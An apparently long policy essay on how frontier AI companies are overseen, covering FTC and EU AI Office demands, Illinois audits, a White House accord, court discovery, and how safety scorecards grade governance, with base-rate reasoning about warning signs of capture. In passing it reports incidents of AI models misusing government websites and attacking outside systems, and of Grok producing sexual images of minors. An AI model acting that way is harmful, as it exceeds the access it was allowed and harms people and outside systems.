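If a company refuses an FTC demand, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, and the company can argue that the demand is too broad. Refusing doesn't bring an automatic fine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI has promised to cooperate. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an agency spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent demands to both companies but declined to say more about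 the investigation, which began in the summer. The FTC had announced no findings when it sent the demands. The documents will stay confidential unless the agency brings a case or settles, so the public might learn very little if the investigation clears both companies.

The FTC is not fully independent of the politics around AI either. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration has been openly hostile to Anthropic's chief executive. The demands may be a sound response to a serious run of incidents, and the agency sent them to OpenAI too. But officials can use the same power to punish a company for its opinions, so it would help to know whether the FTC responds the same way to similar incidents at different companies.

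California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach. His office is unusually well placed to do so because it can enforce SB 53 and supervises the OpenAI Foundation as a charity. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in autumn 2026, mentions no findings from the investigation.

The House Oversight Committee opened its inquiry into Altman's outside interests with a letter dated 8 May 2026, and the campaigners report no findings from that either. A congressional committee can subpoena documents on almost any subject Congress might legislate on, so it could examine conflicts of interest that break no consumer law. But it can't fine anyone, and if a witness defies a subpoena, the committee usually has to rely on the Justice Department or a court to enforce it. House subpoenas also lapse when a new Congress begins, next in January 2027.

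The White House may now learn about some congressional requests early. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify it "immediately" of requests from Congress about their government work, according to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order shouldn't affect questions about Altman's private investments, but it could matter if Congress asked an AI company what it had told officials about a dangerous model.

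The EU's AI Office can demand technical documents from AI providers under Article 91 of the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that receives a request may have done nothing wrong.

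### Inspections and audits

Documents can be accurate and still mislead if the staff who wrote them misunderstood the model. The AI Office can therefore evaluate a model itself under Article 92, with outside experts and access to the model's code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these evaluations can take place before a release. These powers are much closer to stop authority than anything in the three state laws.

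The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Several companies each release new models several times a year, so the unit can examine only a few of them in depth. According to Gao, anyone can complain to the office about a suspected violation, businesses that build on a model can report that its provider withheld required information, and people who work with AI providers can report problems in confidence. These reports may help the unit choose which models to examine.

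Illinois leaves inspection to private auditors. From 2028, a large developer must hire one every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements for its framework and public reports. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the company can require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. None of the other laws requires a company to hire an outsider to assess that authority.

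The law also partly protects the auditor's independence. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to hire it again, much as the plants in Gujarat did when their auditors underreported pollution.

A company can pass the audit by following a weak framework, because the auditor judges whether the company kept its promises, not whether they were adequate. The company also redacts the audit report before publishing it, and the copy it must send to the state has the same redactions. Officials could ask why a passage is missing, but the law gives them no clear right to read it.

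New York almost had an audit requirement too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described provisions for annual independent audits and for official access to unredacted safety protocols. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it contains neither provision. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, which is a plausible reason for the change. Companies would like the change, but that alone does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

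### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which should receive reports from everyone in the first three layers and make sure someone fixes the problems they find.

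The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

If companies keep to the accord, the committee could still be useful, because a safety team could bypass the chief executive and report to independent directors. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy doesn't guarantee that. But the accord is too weak in one respect: it asks the committee to oversee and receive reports, not to halt anything. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has more power under the company's agreement with California. At SpaceX, Musk could replace the directors on such a committee if they displeased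 him.

The accord may be enforceable indirectly. If a company falsely advertised that it followed the accord, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, and shareholders might sue if the claim appeared in a securities filing. A company can reduce that risk by saying as little as possible about the accord after signing it.

The administration has since made one firmer demand. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents, according to Curi. Congress has passed no frontier AI law to enforce this demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that waited a month to comply.

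### What court cases bring out

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, is how the public learned the extent of Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI was privately held, so it had no general duty to publish deals in which its executives had an interest. Its board knew about the stakes but had no reason to announce them.

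Discovery is good at finding such facts because the party asking the questions wants to win. Musk's lawyers could read internal messages, question the people who wrote them, and ask again if an answer was evasive. Many of those messages were written before anyone expected a court to see them. Former employees had to testify even if they didn't want to, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse a witness from answering in court. A judge also decides what the company can keep secret.

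It is also slow. The public heard Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's sworn accounts of Altman's 2023 dismissal about two and a half years later. By then OpenAI had replaced most of its board and completed its restructuring, and the attorneys general had negotiated their conditions. Some of the testimony might have been useful in those negotiations.

Discovery depends on luck, because it requires someone with a legal claim, a great deal of money, and a reason not to settle. Musk had all three, but few people who worry about AI safety do. The jury decided that he had sued too late. If the court had been able to decide that at the start, it might have dismissed the case before most of the evidence came out. A settlement could also have kept that evidence private.

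Companies can make such cases rarer by adopting bylaws like SpaceX's that send disputes to arbitration, where documents and testimony usually stay confidential. Trial evidence is also selective, because each side's lawyers present what helps their client. Musk's lawyers, for example, had no reason to look for messages in which Altman took a safety warning seriously.

Public officials can also use discovery, and their cases depend less on one wealthy person having a grievance. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their claims are unproven. If the case lasts long enough, it could produce evidence of who approved the chatbot's release and what they knew about the dangers, regardless of who wins.

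### The costs of disclosure

The direct cost of the reporting laws is probably modest for companies with over $500 million in revenue, because they already wrote safety frameworks voluntarily and the three states use similar definitions. A company can send much the same report to each state by the shortest deadline. All three laws also let officials accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if one with equivalent standards is created. In New York, the large developers will share the cost of the office that supervises them. This is much less worrying than an auditor's fee because the developers can't withhold the money from an official they dislike.

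Investigations place a heavier burden on companies. Lawyers answering a 50-page demand may have to search years of messages and interview the safety staff who should be fixing the problem. Each extra copy of a sensitive document also gives hackers another chance to steal it.

Forced disclosure can also discourage people from writing things down. If an engineer's blunt email about a risk could appear in court, a company lawyer may advise her to telephone instead. The directors would then have fewer written warnings to read, and nobody could later check what the engineer had said. Similarly, a company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise less or use vaguer terms. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training, though the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part. Outsiders should check whether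 frameworks become vaguer as more states make them enforceable.

Vague promises would also make it easier for paperwork to replace scrutiny. A company could publish a framework, file every quarterly summary and pass its annual audit without anyone in government asking a difficult question. The people filing the reports might believe they were making the company safer. A lot of official activity is not much reassurance, since Credit Suisse collapsed despite frequent on-site reviews.

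OpenAI seems to think reporting is not enough. After the Hugging Face breach, it wrote to California's governor to ask for independent audits and shutdown controls under SB 53. The *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges this request but objects that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. The request would be more convincing if the company had already given an outsider the power it wanted the law to require.

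The number of reports officials receive doesn't show whether they examine them. California's annual report would be more informative if it included how many submissions the state had questioned, how often a company had changed its plans as a result, and how long that took. None of these figures would expose a trade secret, but SB 53 does not require the state to publish them.

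## Scoring companies and judging what the scores prove

An official who receives a safety framework, quarterly summaries and an audit report from every large AI company may not have time to read them all closely, and investors and journalists have even less. Several organisations therefore read such documents and publish grades. The grades make companies easy to compare, but each depends on many small choices about what to count and how much weight to give it. A reader who doesn't know those choices can easily mistake a good grade for proof that somebody supervises the company well.

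### From a document to a grade

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has rated AI companies since 2024. Its first system, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, marked companies out of five, and none came close to a strong score. SaferAI's researchers later published a much more detailed method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve companies that had published a safety framework as promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

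1. *Criteria.* Raters first decide what a good company would do. Stelling and colleagues adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One asks whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk.
2. *Evidence.* They read only the frameworks and left out model reports and research papers, because a framework is a formal commitment and some companies publish far more than others. For that criterion, the evidence was the framework's description of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
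3. *Marks.* Each criterion receives one of seven marks, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention it to 100% if the commitment is exemplary. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". OpenAI received 90% for its board committee and 0% for internal audit.
4. *Weights.* The marks combine into six governance scores: 28% for decision-making, 48% for advice and challenge, 25% for audit, 45% for oversight, 20% for culture and 53% for transparency. Their weights are 25%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The weighted average is 35%.
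5. *Raters.* One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions, which cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. Two more then checked every score for consistency.
6. *Company replies.* Some raters send companies a questionnaire. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lets them contest their scores. Stelling and colleagues relied on the published text.

The weighting can make an overall score insensitive to the safeguards that matter most. OpenAI's board committee is one of the few bodies that can stop a release, but the criterion covering it makes up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. If OpenAI abolished the committee, its overall score would fall only from 33% to about 31%.

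The choice of criteria also determines whether companies look good or bad overall. An earlier scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 policies in a government paper on emerging AI safety practices, and the best company met 82% of them. The best overall score in Stelling and colleagues' study was 34%. The two studies used different evidence, but much of the gap probably arises because Stelling and colleagues compared AI companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean a company controls a third of its risks. The Leverhulme researchers put their spreadsheet online so readers could enter different scores and see the effect on the results, which is a good way to show how much depends on judgement.

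### Governance promises in twelve frameworks

Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% on board risk committees, with 90% each. Anthropic received 25% because its board saw the safety reports but had no dedicated risk committee. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust earned it 75% on a separate criterion for oversight outside the board.

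Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it stated that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. Eight companies had no executive responsible for risk, and only G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a proper risk committee among its managers. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

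A zero means that the framework doesn't mention the item being scored, which can be misleading. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia scored zero, but as large listed companies they presumably have internal auditors. Their scores mean that they had not publicly given those auditors a role in AI safety, which doesn't rule out internal checks.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis. They suggest that nobody may yet know how to do risk analysis well for frontier AI, whereas good governance practices exist and most companies haven't adopted them. This seems right for audit and board committees, which banks have long had. But companies outside the leading five earned the highest marks on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company with less capable models may find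 it easy to make promises it won't soon have to keep.

A fixed checklist is especially useful for finding promises that a company has weakened. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. xAI changed many instances of "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Both companies' scores fell on the affected criteria.

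Scores can also change when a company has changed nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published some of SaferAI's earlier marks in *Risk Identification* (2025). Meta scored 33% there for identifying risks and 23% in the later study. OpenAI's mark for justifying its choice of which risks to leave out rose from 10% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind revising their frameworks during the analysis, so the raters probably changed their minds about Meta and OpenAI. A difference of a few points between companies is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

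The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 49% is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI has been rewriting its own since August. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anyone who quotes a score should check which version of the framework the raters read.

### The AI Safety Index and where raters disagree

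The *AI Safety Index* covers much more than frameworks. For the fourth edition, dated July 2026, Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, organized under 37 indicators. They used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded only the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or disagreed sharply.

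Anthropic came first overall with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI received an F. The table compares the governance grades with the July 2025 edition and with the study of twelve frameworks.

| Company | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Framework study: governance | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B | 49% | 25% | 25% |
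| OpenAI | C- | C | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | D- | D+ | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | C- | F | 16% | 0% | 10% |

*The last two columns are individual criteria from the framework study.*

Both sets of raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second but ranked the other three companies in opposite orders. xAI has the highest governance score of the three in the framework study and the lowest grade in the index. One reason is that Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers, whereas the index also considers whether outsiders can read the policy and how the company has treated its staff. The framework study's order may also be partly due to chance, since only four points separate the three companies.

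The word "governance" also means different things in the two. Three of the four governance indicators in the index concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. The grade barely reflects whether directors ever overrule the chief executive, so Anthropic's B is not a verdict on its board. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and OpenAI for the disputed dismissal of a safety executive.

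Scorers also disagree about Google DeepMind's overall performance. It scored one point below Meta in the framework study, but AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave it 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other raters count safety research and model reports, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of both. Their study scores companies on firm promises, and Google DeepMind's framework makes few.

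Agreement between raters isn't always independent confirmation. For its safety frameworks domain, the index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though the index's own experts do the grading. If SaferAI overlooked a document, those experts might miss it too.

Raters have interests too, so the questions about auditors' independence also apply to them. The index's information-sharing domain has ten indicators. One is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A well-governed company could disagree with that statement. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel criticised Anthropic's draft bill. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 then came second for governance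 in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and published their reasons for every mark, so readers can check whether they were generous.

### Gaming, paper promises and the penalty for candour

Once companies care about a score, some will look for the easiest way to raise it. Stelling and colleagues published a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, and the web version of the index lists changes that the Future of Life Institute says companies could make "with relatively modest effort". This advice can help companies improve, but they can also use it just to look better. If OpenAI added a sentence like Microsoft's about internal audit, its mark on that criterion might rise from 0% to 50%, even without any audit taking place. That would lift its governance score from 35% to 40%.

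xAI shows how far a promise can be from what a company does. It scored 75% for commitments to report its risks publicly. But it had released its Grok 4 model without the customary report on the model's tests, although its framework promised to share such results. Stelling and colleagues mention this case themselves and warn that they take frameworks at face value. News coverage can lose that warning. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, and the article explained that 0% meant a framework didn't mention something. The headline was about practices, which the raters had not observed.

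The index relies less on promises, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it too rests largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

Because of this reliance, companies can be criticised for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use of its models, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. The recommendation is sensible, but a company that did the same thing without disclosing it would not have received this criticism. Similarly, Anthropic explained at length why it had narrowed its promise to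 pause training, and one reviewer said that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

If raters gave undisclosed information the lowest possible score, companies would gain nothing by hiding it. But this would be unfair to small companies with few staff to write documents, and would treat honest companies with poor paperwork as if they were concealing something. The index's reviewers faced this problem with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. All three received an F for governance.

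A better solution may be to publish two scores, one that assumes the worst about everything a company hasn't disclosed and one that assumes the best. Suppose a company earns 30 of the 60 points for which there is evidence, and another 40 points depend on facts it hasn't disclosed. Its score lies between 30 and 70. The width of that range would measure the company's secrecy separately from its conduct, and the company could narrow the range by answering questions.

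### What governance scores predicted at ordinary companies

Ordinary companies have a much longer record than AI companies for testing whether governance scores predict anything. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied about 1,500 large American companies using data from the 1990s. They gave each company one point for every provision, out of 24, that weakened shareholders' power over management. An investor who bought the companies with the lowest scores and bet against those with the highest would have earned about 8.5% a year more than the risk justified. Companies with stronger shareholder rights were also worth more and made higher profits.

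Most of the 24 provisions turned out not to matter much. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell found in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009) that six of them accounted for the pattern:

- staggered boards, on which only some of the directors face election each year;
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws;
- supermajority requirements for mergers;
- supermajority requirements for changes to the charter;
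- poison pills, which make a hostile takeover ruinously expensive;
- golden parachutes, which pay executives generously if they lose their jobs in a takeover.

Companies with more of these six provisions had lower valuations and returns. Counting the other 18 mostly added noise, which is a reason to be wary of an AI scorecard with 65 criteria.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang found in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (2013) that buying well-governed companies no longer beat the market in the 2000s. They argue that investors had learned to recognise good governance and already paid more for shares in companies that had it. Good governance was still associated with higher company value and better operating performance, which supports their explanation. Others doubt that the original returns had much to do with governance. Shane Johnson, Theodore Moorman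 and Sorin Sorescu reported in 2009 that those returns disappeared when they adjusted more carefully for the companies' industries.

Commercial governance ratings did worse when Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker tested ratings from four firms in *Rating the Ratings* (2010). Most of the ratings did little or nothing to predict which companies would later correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits or perform badly, although one that drew heavily on accounting data did somewhat better. The ratings also agreed poorly with one another, even though all four firms claimed to measure the quality of governance.

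Governance may still be important, but this evidence shows that a plausible checklist can fail to identify companies heading for trouble, even when professionals paid by investors apply it. Ratings of AI companies are newer, and nobody has tested them in this way.

The older indices can't simply replace them. They measure whether shareholders can discipline managers, so they would count a body like Anthropic's trust as a defect even if it protected the public. The first two studies also left out companies with more than one class of shares, because their voting arrangements were too different to compare. That would exclude Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic.

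Testing the AI scores directly is difficult because there are only about five frontier companies, so a single bad month at one of them could make a rating look excellent or useless. In 2026, the best-known cases of models attacking or misusing outside systems came from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though they have the highest governance scores. But these two companies build some of the most capable models, and Anthropic found several of its incidents only because it searched for them. xAI's record fits its low grade better, since the index's reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale.

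### How much a sign should change a judgement

A single warning sign is easier to reason about than a score, because we can ask how often it would appear if nothing were wrong. Suppose 10% of 1,000 companies are captured, and a certain sign appears in 80% of the captured companies and 30% of the others. The sign would then appear in 80 captured companies and 270 others, so only about 23% of the 350 companies with the sign would be captured.

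The sign is much more common among captured companies, but most companies that show it are innocent because innocent companies far outnumber captured ones. If a second sign has the same frequencies and is independent of the first, 64 captured companies and 81 innocent ones show both, which raises the probability of capture to about 44%.

| Evidence about a company | Captured companies | Other companies | Probability of capture |
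|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One sign present | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Two independent signs present | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| Two signs present, with a common cause | 72 | 162 | 31% |
| First sign checked and absent | 20 | 630 | 3% |

*All figures are hypothetical.*

Two signs are independent here if knowing about one doesn't help predict the other once we know whether the company is captured. Many of the signs in AI companies aren't independent. For example, if a founder holds a majority of the votes, a board that joined under him and an unused veto both follow from that majority. An observer could list these as three signs, but they would appear together even if he ran the company responsibly.

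Suppose that, because of such a common cause, 90% of the captured companies with the first sign also have the second, as do 60% of the other companies with the first sign (fourth row of the table). The second sign then raises the probability from 23% to only 31%. If the two signs always appeared together, the second would add nothing, so it is better to look for a second sign with a different origin. For a founder-controlled company, an unusual exit agreement is stronger evidence of capture than another fact about its board.

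Rare signs can be more informative than common ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are captured, and a sign appears in 20% of those but in 1% of the others. It would miss most captured companies, but 20 of the 29 companies that showed it (69%) would be captured. OpenAI's former exit agreement was presumably closer to this kind of sign than a rise in lobbying, since nearly every large company lobbies.

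Nobody knows the real frequencies. If 30% of companies were captured instead of 10%, one ordinary sign would raise the probability to 53% and two independent signs to 75%. Two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it is probably captured, because one of them started out believing capture was more common. The calculation shows which numbers they disagree about but can't settle which are right.

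### Twelve signs and the facts that would decide between explanations

Investigating one sign properly is often more useful than adding another to the list. The table lists the main signs discussed so far and, for each, the last column gives a fact that would help decide between the worrying explanation and the innocent one.

| Warning sign | Observable evidence | Innocent explanation | Fact that would help decide |
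|---|---|---|---|
| A few people control the votes | Share classes and voting rules in the charter or prospectus | They protect long-term or safety goals from impatient investors | Whether they have given up profit for safety when nothing forced them to |
| Directors owe their seats to the chief executive | Dates of appointment, nominations, membership of overlapping boards | A successful chief executive stays a long time | Whether these directors have refused him something he badly wanted |
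| Executives own stakes in suppliers | Court records, securities filings | They invested early in an industry with few good suppliers | Who approved the deal, and what competing suppliers offered |
| The board has never used its veto | Approved releases, with no known refusals | Managers drop proposals they expect the board to refuse | Minutes showing that directors demanded changes before managers decided |
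| Suppliers also finance the company | Share purchases, loans, long leases | Training models takes a great deal of capital | A clause that ties money to a release date or revenue target |
| Nobody explains who took a decision | Procedures without names, unpublished agreements | Security or trade secrets | Whether the company shows the material to a bound outsider |
| A public promise becomes weaker | Dated copies of the text | The company learned that the old promise didn't work | Internal documents from before the change that give the reason |
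| News of an incident arrives late | A timeline of the incident | Staff had not yet understood it | The date on which someone senior knew what had happened |
| The company chooses, pays or edits its auditor | Contracts, redactions, business ties | Few outsiders are qualified | Whether an independent team that repeats the work gets the same result |
| Staff who raise concerns leave or stay silent | Exit agreements, dismissals soon after warnings | Misconduct, or no real problem to report | How the company treated others who did the same thing without raising a concern |
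| A company breaks up or moves its safety team | Reporting lines, departures, empty posts | Safety staff can influence models earlier | Whether someone has the time and authority for each of the old tasks |
| Officials adopt a company's position | Drafts, meeting records, lobbying reports, job moves | The company was right | What officials had planned before, and what independent experts advised |

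Outsiders can often find the evidence in the second column, but most of the facts that would settle the question are in minutes, contracts and messages that only the company has and could choose to release. If it could easily and safely prove an innocent explanation but refuses to, that refusal is weak evidence against the company.

Anyone who uses the table should check all twelve signs and record the absent ones too. If each sign appeared independently in 30% of well-run companies, about three-quarters of well-run companies would show at least three. A critic who reported only those signs could make almost any of these companies look captured, and the company could reply with an equally selective list of the signs it doesn't show.
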